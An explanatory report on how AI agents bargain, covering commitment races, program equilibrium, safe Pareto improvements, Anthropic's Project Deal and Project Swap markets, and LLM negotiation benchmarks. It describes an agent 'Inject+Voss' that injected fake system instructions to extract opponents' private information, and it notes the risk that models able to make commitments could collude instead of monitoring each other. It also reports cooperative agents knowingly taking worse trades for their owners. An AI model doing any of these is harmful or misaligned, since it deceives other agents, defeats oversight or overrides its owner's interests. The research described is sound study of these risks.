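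Modern AI systems may be very hard to read in this way because their commitments may be implicit in the huge lists of numbers that make up a neural network. Di Giovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. Each party also has to show that the code it shared is the code that controls its behaviour.

### The advantage of being predictable

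A program can benefit from being easy to read. Suppose A's program has one line, which demands 90 dollars, and B's sophisticated program works out the best reply to whatever it faces. B will get nothing if its program demands more than 10 dollars, so the program demands 10. A gets 90 dollars because B's program can predict what A's will do. In the contest over two markets, by contrast, the firm that could predict its rival gained.

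B could instead submit a program that refuses anything less than 50. If A could read this program before choosing its own, A would demand no more than 50. But if A can't understand it, the refusal can't influence A's choice, and both may get nothing. B's best remedy may be to put the refusal in a short, separate piece of code that A can check.

A's advantage also depends on committing before B does. Clifton illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other must swerve or crash. Both drivers therefore want to do this as early as possible, and they crash if both do it. Clifton calls this a commitment race, following Daniel Kokotajlo, who raised the problem in 2019. Clifton warns that AI agents or their overseers might rush to commit to threats for the same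 reason.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may bind their successors before learning that the demands conflict. If each picked a random moment in a day and verification took an hour, this would happen about 8 percent of the time. If both were racing to be first, they would probably commit closer together, and the risk would be higher.

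One reply is that a rigid demand is worthwhile only if the other side is likely enough to yield. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two AI assistants that must choose the same one of three meeting slots. Slot 1 is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, slot 2 is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If they choose different slots, there is no meeting and both get nothing. Suppose B's assistant insists on slot 2 and might yield only if it sees that A's is committed to slot 1. A can get 1 for certain by accepting slot 2, so insisting on slot 1 is worthwhile only if the probability that B's assistant will yield is above one third. But the parties' estimates may be wrong. If each thinks the other will probably yield, both insist and there is no meeting.

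Transparency could reduce the danger or add to it. Clifton notes that a country that watches another closely may discover a doomsday device before it is ready. But in a game of chicken, a driver has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

An AI could also promise to drop its demand if the other AI has already made a conflicting one. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would solve the problem, because the other AI could exploit the promise by making a high demand. Each AI might therefore prefer to keep its own commitment unconditional.

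In a June 2026 post, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni considers a party that refuses to look at the other's commitments. Suppose Bob wants to commit to a high demand only because he expects Alice to see the commitment and give way. Alice might deter him by blocking her own access to that information until she can make a good commitment herself. This is risky because Bob might do the same.

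Before bargaining, the agents in DiGiovanni's model can commit to some limits on the program they will use, open or close channels of information, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. Their commitments can be conditional. In one simplified example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if the two sides disagree. If Bob can read this program in time, he has no reason to commit to demanding 60 percent. DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium, because they may be wrong about each other's commitments.

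### Revealing a type on condition

So far, A and B have each known what every outcome is worth to the other. Di Giovanni and Clifton extend program equilibrium to parties with private information. Each party submits a device that examines the other devices, then decides which other parties to reveal its owner's type to and what to do in the game. A device can withhold a type but cannot report a false one.

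In the equilibrium they construct, the devices first check whether everyone has submitted the agreed device. If so, they all reveal their types and carry out an agreed plan that depends on those types. If one party has submitted something else, the others tell it nothing and choose the actions that hold its payoff as low as possible.

Di Giovanni and Clifton's folk theorem is that an outcome can be an equilibrium exactly when the parties can bring it about and every type of every party expects at least as much as it could secure against such punishment. Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for devices that cannot reveal types, but her theorem also requires outcomes to be incentive compatible. Di Giovanni and Clifton can drop that condition because a party that reveals its type cannot lie about it.

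This removes the obstacle in the sale between a seller with cost c and a buyer with value v. Their devices could reveal both numbers and trade at the midpoint whenever v exceeds c. Both parties accept this plan because the worst either can do to the other is refuse to trade. A buyer with value v gains v²/4 on average, half of what a rule would have to give him to get him to report v honestly. Together, the two parties make every worthwhile trade and gain the full 1/6 on average, without a subsidy.

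When agents can prove their type, sometimes they all do so, because others treat silence as bad news. Di Giovanni and Clifton give an example in which this fails. Country 1 offers to divide a territory and does not know whether country 2 is strong enough to prefer war to the offer. Country 2 could admit inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also discover which of two sites is its weak point. Suppose country 1 would gain 0.1 by attacking the right site and lose 0.2 by attacking the wrong one. It would lose 0.05 on average by guessing, so it would attack only if it knew the site. Country 2 may therefore keep the inspectors out even if this leads to war. With a conditional commitment device, it could admit them only if country 1 had committed to a settlement and to leaving the weak point alone.

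To implement this, Di Giovanni and Clifton adapt Oesterheld's simulation method. Their program simulates the others to check whether they reveal their types and carry out the plan, and with a small probability it cooperates without completing this check. Simulated programs get no information about how deep in the chain of simulations they are, since a program with that information could behave well in simulations and defect in the real game. The result is only approximately an equilibrium. If the probability of cooperating without completing the check is 1 percent, a party can gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game by deviating.

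Reading a program's code may also reveal the private information stored in it, before the program has agreed to disclose anything. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the information in a separate module. Or the agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only the agreed decisions. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. They concede that today's institutions and AI systems are neither transparent enough nor able to make such strong commitments. Their theorem does not determine which of the many possible efficient outcomes the parties would choose.

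### When fairness rules clash

Parties that know each other's payoffs may still disagree about what is fair. In the 100-dollar example with a risk-averse B, A's program might demand the 66.7 dollars that the Nash solution gives A, while B's program demands the 38.2 dollars that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives B. Together the demands exceed the 100 dollars by 4.9, so both parties get nothing.

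| A's rule | B's rule | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nash | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 38.2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash | 61.8 | 33.3 |
| Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0 | 0 |

Insisting on the rule that favors it is risky for either party. A should insist on the Nash rule only if it is at least 93 percent sure that B will apply it too, and B needs about the same confidence that A will apply the other rule. But a program that treats its rule as a principle won't make this calculation.

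In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied such conflicts in experiments with simple learning agents. In one game, two agents repeatedly choose between two options and get nothing in any round in which their choices differ. The first option pays one agent 4 and the other 1, and the second pays each agent 2. Maximizing the total favours the first option, while protecting the worse-off agent favours the second. The Nash rule favours tossing a fair coin to choose the option, which pays the agents 3 and 1.5 on average. Fairness can at least rule out extreme demands. For example, if the options paid (15, 10) and (1, 11), no rule that treats both agents alike would select the second.

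Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated. In games with several defensible divisions, they did somewhat worse even when they had learned the same fairness rule, and much worse when they had learned different ones. Agents trained by a method with no explicit fairness rule also failed to coordinate, because separate training runs settled on different divisions. In a more complex game, some agents mistook their partner's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

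The researchers then gave agents a set of acceptable rules. An agent that noticed the other following a different rule picked again from its set. This greatly improved cooperation, and in the two-option game coordination failed only when the two sets had no rule in common. But accepting more rules can leave an agent with less money. If A accepts both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B accepts only Kalai–Smorodinsky, they use Kalai–Smorodinsky, and A gets 61.8 dollars instead of 66.7. These agents were small and knew each other's payoffs, so the experiments show how the problem arises but not how often advanced AI systems would face it.

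### Safe Pareto improvements

A and B may be able to limit the damage without settling which rule is fair. In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how the parties bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. In the earlier war example, state A would win the disputed territory with probability 0.6. If both states accept that estimate, they can avoid the losses from fighting by replacing any war with a lottery that gives A the territory with the same probability.

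Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how this can work in a version of Chicken. Player 2 has a third option, to concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 always does better by swerving, so they never concede. The players can agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and let these choices determine what they actually do.

| Choices (player 1, player 2) | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
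|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays player 2 an amount worth 3. If both write "dare", they actually crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. They deliberately keep this outcome bad because they would be more willing to dare if it were harmless.

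Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Rescaling payoffs this way doesn't affect which choices a player prefers, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players will choose as they would have before the change. Each player then does at least as well as before, even if the two disagree about what they would have chosen in the original game. In their experiments with randomly generated games, allowing payments between players made such improvements considerably more common and larger.

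DiGiovanni and colleagues instead construct improvements from programs that renegotiate. Such a program has a default way of bargaining and follows these steps:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default.
2. It works out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, each program names a set of outcomes that are at least as good for both parties.
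4. If the sets overlap, the programs carry out one of the best outcomes they have in common. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

Naming sets makes agreement easier, because the parties might otherwise insist on different improvements and recreate the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, both parties are willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee each party at least its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least. In the scheduling game, that payoff is 1 for each party, so a clash over slots 1 and 2 leads to a meeting in slot 3.

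Suppose the only contracts available to A and B are the Nash division and the Kalai–Smorodinsky division. The guarantee then gives A at least 61.8 dollars and B at least 33.3, even if they have to throw away the other 4.9. If they can divide the 100 dollars in any way, each is guaranteed only zero, because the efficient outcome each likes least gives everything to the other. This protects them only if a failure would leave them with less than zero, for instance because each would spend 20 dollars on a lawsuit. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that their assumptions cannot guarantee anything better than this minimum.

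The proof assumes that both parties know all the payoffs, choose their programs at the same time, and can read each other's code exactly. They must also believe that being willing to renegotiate won't make the other side bargain harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this plausible because the fallback gives the other side no more than it would get by giving in completely.

### Doubts about adoption

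The fallback can still encourage higher demands. With only the two contracts, B would normally insist on 38.2 dollars only if it was about 93 percent sure that A would accept. With the fallback, B gets 33.3 dollars even if the demands clash, the same as if it had given in, so it loses nothing by insisting. The same is true for A, so both insist and together always lose 4.9 dollars. If B would have given in without the fallback, A is 4.9 dollars worse off for having offered it.

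The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects parties to join such a scheme only if it doesn't raise the other side's demands. One condition is that A's demand must not depend on whether B takes part. A stricter one is that A must demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that B would not take part. A program that always demands 66.7 dollars meets the first condition but fails the second if A would have chosen 61.8 had it known there would be no fallback. The Center has not settled whether the stricter condition is necessary. It has also found that one program in the 2024 paper offers the fallback too freely, which invites exploitation, and it expects a conditional offer to fix this.

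The Center thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement, but worries that early decisions could prevent this. It hopes to preserve one method called the surrogate goal, in which an agent gives its successor an extra goal that the agent does not care about. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor can then threaten that goal instead, and carrying out the threat does less real harm. A developer might accidentally rule this out with a sensible-looking ban on changing an AI's values without human approval. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend hasty commitments of this kind, and reports from informal experience that they mostly reason poorly about the subject.

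Better tools for commitment could also undermine safety proposals that rely on AI models to monitor one another, because models that can make credible promises to each other might collude instead. UK AISI lists collusion and commitment among its open research problems for this reason.

A difference in computing power could also keep the parties from using a fallback that would benefit both. Before B accepts the fallback, it may need to check what A's program would have demanded if B had refused, which requires understanding A's code well enough to predict that demand. The Center suggests that a surrogate goal might be easier to verify, since B would only have to confirm that A had changed its successor's goals and left the bargaining to the successor.

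## Project Deal and Project Swap: stronger and weaker models in one market

Agents built on language models can't easily read each other's code, so they bargain in ordinary sentences. One person's agent may also run on a better model than another's. In December 2025, Anthropic set up a market to find out how much this matters. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 69 employees in San Francisco let agents running on the company's Claude models buy and sell belongings for them.

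### One market, run four times

Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent and gave everyone a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, a workplace chat program, without consulting the people they represented.

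Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel with the same employees. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the most capable models available. In the other two, each employee's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. The employees did not know how the versions differed or which one would count. The version that counted used only Opus agents, which made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

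In one sale between two Opus agents, the buyer's agent announced before finding a seller that it had up to 100 dollars for the right bicycle. This revealed information that a buyer in the double auction gains by hiding. The seller's agent offered a folding bike in need of repair for around 75 dollars, the buyer's agent countered with 55, and they settled on 65. When a Haiku agent was selling, the same buyer got the same bike for 38 dollars.

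### What the stronger model gained

One bike is little evidence, so Anthropic compared each person's results across the two mixed markets. It also compared the prices of 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The ranges are approximate and derived from Anthropic's p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

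| Outcome | Effect of Opus | Rough 95% range | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.8 to 3.3 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | −0.2 to 13.5 | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.3 to 5.1 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | −4.4 to −0.5 | 0.015 |

The two price effects are each about an eighth of the mean price of 20.05 dollars. They are a fifth or more of the median price of 12 dollars, but the mean is the better comparison because the effects are also averages, and a few expensive items can move an average a lot. The effect on the chance of a sale is not statistically significant, though the data are as compatible with a rise of 13 percentage points as with no rise.

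The two price effects almost cancel. By these estimates, two Opus agents would trade an item at a price only 23 cents higher than two Haiku agents would. The model matters when the two sides use different ones, and it then shifts money from one side to the other, much as a bargaining weight does. The size of that weight can't be calculated from prices alone, because it also depends on the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. Suppose two equal agents would trade an item at 15 dollars, and an Opus seller would get 17.60 from a Haiku buyer. If the seller would have accepted 5 dollars and the buyer would have paid 25, the seller's share of the surplus rises from 50 to 63 percent. If their limits were 10 and 20, it rises from 50 to 76 percent.

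Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the effect of the buyer's model on the price of the same item, so much of it is probably because the two groups bought different goods. Even the same-item estimates may overstate Opus's advantage in haggling, because completed trades are not a random sample. Opus agents may have been better at finding keen buyers and sellers who would accept low prices, which would still benefit the people they represented.

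The two extra deals per person are a large effect, given that the average participant in the real market took part in about 5.4. Haiku users might otherwise have made some of those extra deals, since an item that one agent buys is no longer available to another. If so, upgrading everyone might produce few additional trades. The four markets completed 782 trades in total, with 186 in the real market, which was all-Opus, and an average of about 199 in the other three. These totals give no sign that the Haiku agents reduced trade, but the evidence is weak because one of the other three markets was also all-Opus.

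### Why participants hardly noticed

Before revealing which of the four markets was real, Anthropic showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in each and asked them to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as neutral. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

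Participants also ranked the four outcomes from best to worst. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus outcome and 11 preferred the Haiku outcome.

Part of the explanation may be that it is hard to tell from a price who got the better of a deal. A seller who would take 30 dollars for a bike gains at both 38 and 65. To know that 38 was a poor result, the seller would have to know how much the buyer was willing to pay. These participants could at least compare four outcomes, while someone with a single agent in a real market would see only one.

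The stakes were also low. The better model gained its user roughly 2.50 dollars a deal, or perhaps 13 or 14 dollars over an average number of deals, not counting the value of any extra deals. Which items a person ended up with could easily matter more than this gain. For example, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, which would have been a poor purchase at any discount.

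But the survey was too small to show that people don't notice the difference. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer their Opus market for statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. If 61 percent of all people preferred the stronger model's results, as 17 of these 28 did, a survey of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in six. The fairness ratings are better evidence because they are nearly identical, not just too noisy to tell apart. They support Anthropic's concern that people with weaker agents might lose money without realizing it, though the company says the experiment was not designed to study this closely.

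### Aggressive instructions

Some employees asked for a friendly agent, since it would be dealing with their colleagues. Others wanted theirs to bargain hard and start with low offers. Claude read all the interviews and classified each person's instructions as aggressive or not.

Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more. These sellers had also stated asking prices about $26 higher on average, and after Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference well within the range of chance. Anthropic concluded that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions.

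The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The estimate for aggressive buyers is too imprecise to rule out a saving of about 3 dollars, which is more than Opus saved its buyers. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but people chose their own instructions, and those who asked for a tough agent may have differed in other ways. A high asking price is also a kind of instruction. It may have earned these sellers more money, or they may have had better things to sell.

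### Agents that barely know their owners

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled follow-up experiment. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. An agent then pitched each book on a trading floor and haggled for something the employee would enjoy.

Participants also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic test how well the agents understood their owners. Of the 45 possible pairs of books, the agent's ranking agreed with its owner's about which book was better in 61 percent, or about 27 pairs. Random guessing would be right for half. Anthropic considers the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

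The agents traded well, but the market delivered less than it could have. Anthropic attributes most of the shortfall to what the agents didn't know about their owners, and less to how the agents traded.

A simple model shows how much harm such ignorance can do. Two people each have a 50 percent chance of preferring the other's book, and each agent judges its own side's preference correctly 61 percent of the time. If the agents swap whenever both expect a gain, they make only 37 percent of the swaps that would benefit both people. Of the swaps they do make, 37 percent help both people, 48 percent help one and hurt the other, and 15 percent hurt both.

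In the classical sale, each party knows its own type. Here the agent is unsure of its owner's type, so it can't reliably judge a proposed agreement, however well it bargains. More computing power might help it infer more from its chat with the owner, but asking the owner a few more questions might help more, since the owner has no reason to lie to it.

But an agent that checks with its owner before every trade saves them little time or effort. *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report based on one in the Financial Times, says that Anthropic is weighing how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation. According to unnamed sources, the company has also considered having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment.

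Anthropic also reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, though 凤凰网 reports that agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better. It also reports that some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their owners would like less so that everyone got one. This may be good for the group, but the owners who got those books may not have agreed to it.

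### A contest between prompts

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, found that instructions mattered a great deal. They had 253 participants write prompts (instructions for a language model) for negotiating agents, which then played each other in a round-robin tournament of about 120,000 negotiations. Every agent ran on the same small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so only the prompts differed. The version published in PNAS in 2026 covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to a press release on GlobeNewswire (2026).

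The agents bargained over the price of a chair, and over a lease and a job offer that each involved several issues. Vaccaro and colleagues had another model score each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest).

Warm agents reached agreement more often but got less from each deal. In negotiations over several issues, the additional deals more than made up for this. For example, a warm agent that reaches a deal in 80 percent of its negotiations and gets 45 points from each deal would average 36 points per negotiation, while a cold agent that reaches a deal in half of them and gets 60 points from each would average 30. Dominant agents got more from the deals they made, though the joint gain was somewhat smaller, and they were not significantly more or less likely to reach a deal.

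Agents bargained very differently depending on their prompts. An agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was prompted to use ruthless tactics, did poorly because its opponents kept walking away. The overall winner, "NegoMate", reasoned step by step before each negotiation about its role, the importance of each issue, and when it should walk away. It reached agreement in 81 percent of its negotiations. In the 2025 version it ranked in the 99th percentile for creating joint gains and the 93rd for claiming value for itself.

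The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", sent messages disguised as system instructions, a trick that would be useless against a person. It asked the other agent to list three offers, ending with its best and final one, and promised not to see the answer. Agents that followed the instruction revealed the private information their bargaining position depended on.

In the earlier example of a single sale, knowing the buyer's value doubled the seller's average gain from a final offer, so this kind of attack could help an agent as much as a large advantage in bargaining skill. In the tournament, however, opposing agents rated their experience with Inject+Voss among the worst of all. The overall ranking counted these ratings, so Inject+Voss did not win.

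### Model against instructions

The two sets of results can be reconciled. Vaccaro and colleagues used the same model for every agent, so differences between agents could come only from their prompts and from chance. Their tournament shows that prompts can matter, but not whether a better model would have mattered more. Anthropic varied both the prompts and the model in the book experiment, and found that the model mattered more.

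Whether the model or the instructions matter more depends on which models and instructions are compared. Haiku is much weaker than Opus, while "be friendly" and "be tough" may be quite similar as negotiating strategies. If the weaker model had been nearly as good as Opus, or the instructions had included a working prompt injection, the instructions could have mattered more than the model. The tournament's contestants competed for prizes and had five days to test their final prompts against others. The Anthropic employees in Project Deal gave a few preferences in a short interview and could not revise them.

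Besides setting a tone, the winning prompt made GPT-4o-mini reason before each negotiation, so the model did more computation than it otherwise would have. A more capable model might prepare this way without being told to, so a prompt would add less. This would explain why instructions mattered more in the tournament, but none of the three experiments tested this explanation directly.

Market structure may also matter. In the tournament, an agent that drove its opponent away got nothing from that negotiation. In Project Deal, it could turn to another buyer or seller, but so could the other side, which limits how much an agent can gain by bargaining hard. The tournament also had more than 100,000 negotiations, enough to detect effects that would not be visible among Project Deal's 69 people. The same true effect could therefore have produced a significant result in the tournament and an insignificant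 one in the market.

Anthropic notes that Zhu and colleagues (2025) also found that model size affects negotiating ability. But it acknowledges some tension between its results and those of Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies and demographic characteristics affect how well their agents perform.

### Training, computation and the volunteers

Random assignment makes it fairly clear that Opus caused the better results in Project Deal, but it doesn't show which feature of Opus was responsible. Opus and Haiku differ in their training as well as in the amount of computation they use. When a Haiku agent sold a lab-grown ruby, it asked for 40 dollars and let the buyer talk it down to 35. An Opus agent asked for 60 for the same stone, and competing buyers bid the price up to 65. Opus may have worked out that the ruby could fetch more. Or training may have made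 Haiku tend to open with modest asking prices, which one sentence in its instructions might correct.

Only the first explanation would be a computational asymmetry in the sense used here. Separating the two requires giving the same model different amounts of time to reason, which a procurement experiment with nine models does. That experiment also compares the agents with an equilibrium benchmark. Project Deal had no such benchmark, so it is hard to say whether Opus bargained well or only better than Haiku.

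The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which made both models. They traded with colleagues, partly with money from their employer, and some cared more about seeming nice than about the price. Anthropic acknowledges that the group was self-selected and that the market was not especially competitive or adversarial. The gap between models might be larger where agents have more to gain by exploiting each other, or smaller in a market with posted prices and many identical goods, where a buyer needs little skill to find out what something should cost.

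## Nine language models in a procurement negotiation

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) supply the benchmark that Project Deal lacked. They ran 9,840 negotiations in a game with a known equilibrium. A buyer and a seller bargain over how many units the buyer will order and how much it will pay in total. Only the buyer knows how strong demand for the product is. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played both roles.

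### The game and its equilibrium

The seller makes each unit for 30 dollars, and the buyer resells it for 60. Demand averages 80 units for a high-demand buyer and 40 for a low-demand buyer, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. The seller considers the two types equally likely. If the buyer orders q units for a total payment of T,

buyer's profit = 60 × expected sales − T

seller's profit = T − 30q

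An unsold unit is worth nothing. Each unit adds to the joint profit as long as the buyer is more likely than not to sell it, so the best order equals average demand. A low-demand buyer's best order is 40 units, of which it sells about 36 on average because demand sometimes falls short. This leaves a surplus of about 961 dollars after production costs. A high-demand buyer's best order is 80 units, which leaves a surplus of about 2,161 dollars.

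The two sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each agent's prompt states both discount factors, which range from 0.4 to 0.9.

Feng, Lai and Lu worked out the equilibrium in 2015 for talks that the seller opens, and Liang and Xu derived a matching one for talks that the buyer opens. Both equilibria depend on whether a high-demand buyer would gain by posing as a low-demand one. Suppose the buyer opens and both discount factors are 0.9. By Rubinstein's formula, the buyer can keep 52.6 percent of the surplus, so an honest high-demand buyer gains 1,137 dollars. If it claimed low demand, it would get 40 units for 1,655 dollars and resell nearly all of them for 2,400 dollars. It would gain only 745 dollars because, with so few units, it would miss many profitable sales.

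A buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 against the seller's 0.9 keeps only 15.6 percent of the surplus, so it has less to lose by misstating its demand. If its demand is high, it gains 338 dollars by being honest and 389 by claiming low demand. To be believed, a low-demand buyer has to order about 38.3 units, slightly less than it wants. This costs it less than 4 dollars and removes the high-demand buyer's reason to imitate it.

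If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts the first offer, while a low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer, which the seller accepts. The equilibrium therefore takes one round when the buyer opens and an average of 1.5 when the seller does, for an overall average of 1.25 rounds.

### Value, delay and loss-making contracts

The main efficiency results come from 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself, so the two sides differed in what they knew but not in ability. They reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and achieved 95.4 percent of the possible surplus before delay costs, but took 2.98 rounds on average. The last column of the table gives the share of agreements in which at least one side accepted an expected loss.

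| Models | Rounds | Surplus before delay costs | Surplus after delay costs | Loss-making agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship: GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier: GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | – |

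Liang and Xu's conclusion that capability governs how much value agents create holds only before delay costs are counted. The flagship models found better contracts but took longer to agree, and after discounting they did no better than the baseline models. Qwen3-Max and the older Gemini-2.5-Flash both achieved 98.7 percent of the surplus before delay costs. After delay costs, Qwen3-Max kept 50.8 percent and Gemini-2.5-Flash kept 79.3 percent, the most of any model.

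How much the delay matters depends on how much value the contract loses each round. A round between two language models takes seconds, and a firm would rarely lose a tenth of a contract's value in that time, let alone more than half, so Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test. When they removed discounting from the prompts, the agents took 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39, and the contracts were about as efficient as before.

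Loss-making contracts are a more serious failure, because the prompts told both agents never to accept one. In one case a low-demand buyer proposed to pay 2,400 dollars for 40 units and reasoned that it would make a small profit. But the buyer would take in 2,400 dollars only if it sold all 40 units. Its expected revenue was 2,161 dollars, so it had an expected loss of 239 dollars. The order was still the right size, and the seller would have gained 1,200 dollars, so the contract would have created the full surplus of 961 dollars. A firm that checked only the total surplus would therefore miss the buyer's loss.

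Buyers accepted a loss in 5.1 percent of agreements and sellers in 1.4 percent. A seller only has to compare the payment with 30 dollars a unit, while a buyer has to work out expected sales under uncertain demand. Nearly all the losses came from GPT-4o-mini, which accepted one in 36.2 percent of its agreements, and Qwen2.5-14B, which did so in 20.0 percent. These are the only two of the nine models that do not reason at length before they answer, but they are also the oldest, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of general progress. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than the flagships in this experiment, and a firm choosing an agent today has little reason to pick GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2.5-14B.

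### Who gets the surplus

Only some of the negotiations paired different models. In 480 of them, GPT-5.2 bargained with the weaker GPT-5-mini. The table combines these 480 with each model's negotiations against itself. Profits are averages in dollars, before subtracting delay costs.

| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share | Buyer's profit | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 607 | 926 |
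| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | 562 | 931 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 824 | 680 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 655 | 777 |

The better model earns more in either role, but how much more depends on the opponent. Against a GPT-5-mini seller, a buyer that switches from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 raises its share from 41.9 to 52.3 percent and gains 169 dollars, of which 97 come from the seller and 72 from better contracts. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, the same switch raises the buyer's share only from 35.2 to 37.9 percent and gains it 45 dollars, of which 5 come from the seller and 40 from better contracts. This second change in share could easily be due to chance. Judging by a test statistic that Liang and Xu report, the buyer's share had a standard deviation of about 26 points when GPT-5.2 negotiated with itself, so a gap of 2.7 points between two groups of 240 negotiations is only about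 one standard error.

The ranking of providers depends on the role their models play. The next table gives the buyer's share when each of the three flagship models bargains with itself and with the other two.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

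Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller against every buyer, but as a buyer it got the largest share of the three from any given seller. Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest buyer because it got 66.7 percent on average from the other two providers' models, while Qwen3-Max got about 60. That comparison favours Gemini-3-Pro, whose average includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, while Qwen3-Max's own average does not. Qwen3-Max also took the longest to agree with the other two sellers, more than four rounds on average, so it would lose some of its advantage if delay reduced the value of a deal.

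A firm that uses the same model to buy and to sell would therefore get very different results in the two roles. The cause is unclear. The three companies train their models differently, but the prompts may also have contributed. The buyer's prompt described knowing the demand as an advantage, and the seller's prompt described not knowing it as a disadvantage. Some models may have taken this as a hint about who should get more.

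A model's results against itself are even weaker evidence of how it would do against a different opponent. When Liang and Xu doubled the retail price to $120, GPT-4o-mini earned $2,782 as a buyer, even counting its failed talks and bad contracts, while GPT-5.2 earned $2,059. They infer that a firm may not want the most capable model as its buyer. But each buyer negotiated with a copy of itself, so GPT-4o-mini may have earned more because it faced a weaker seller. To test the inference, both buyers would have to face the same seller.

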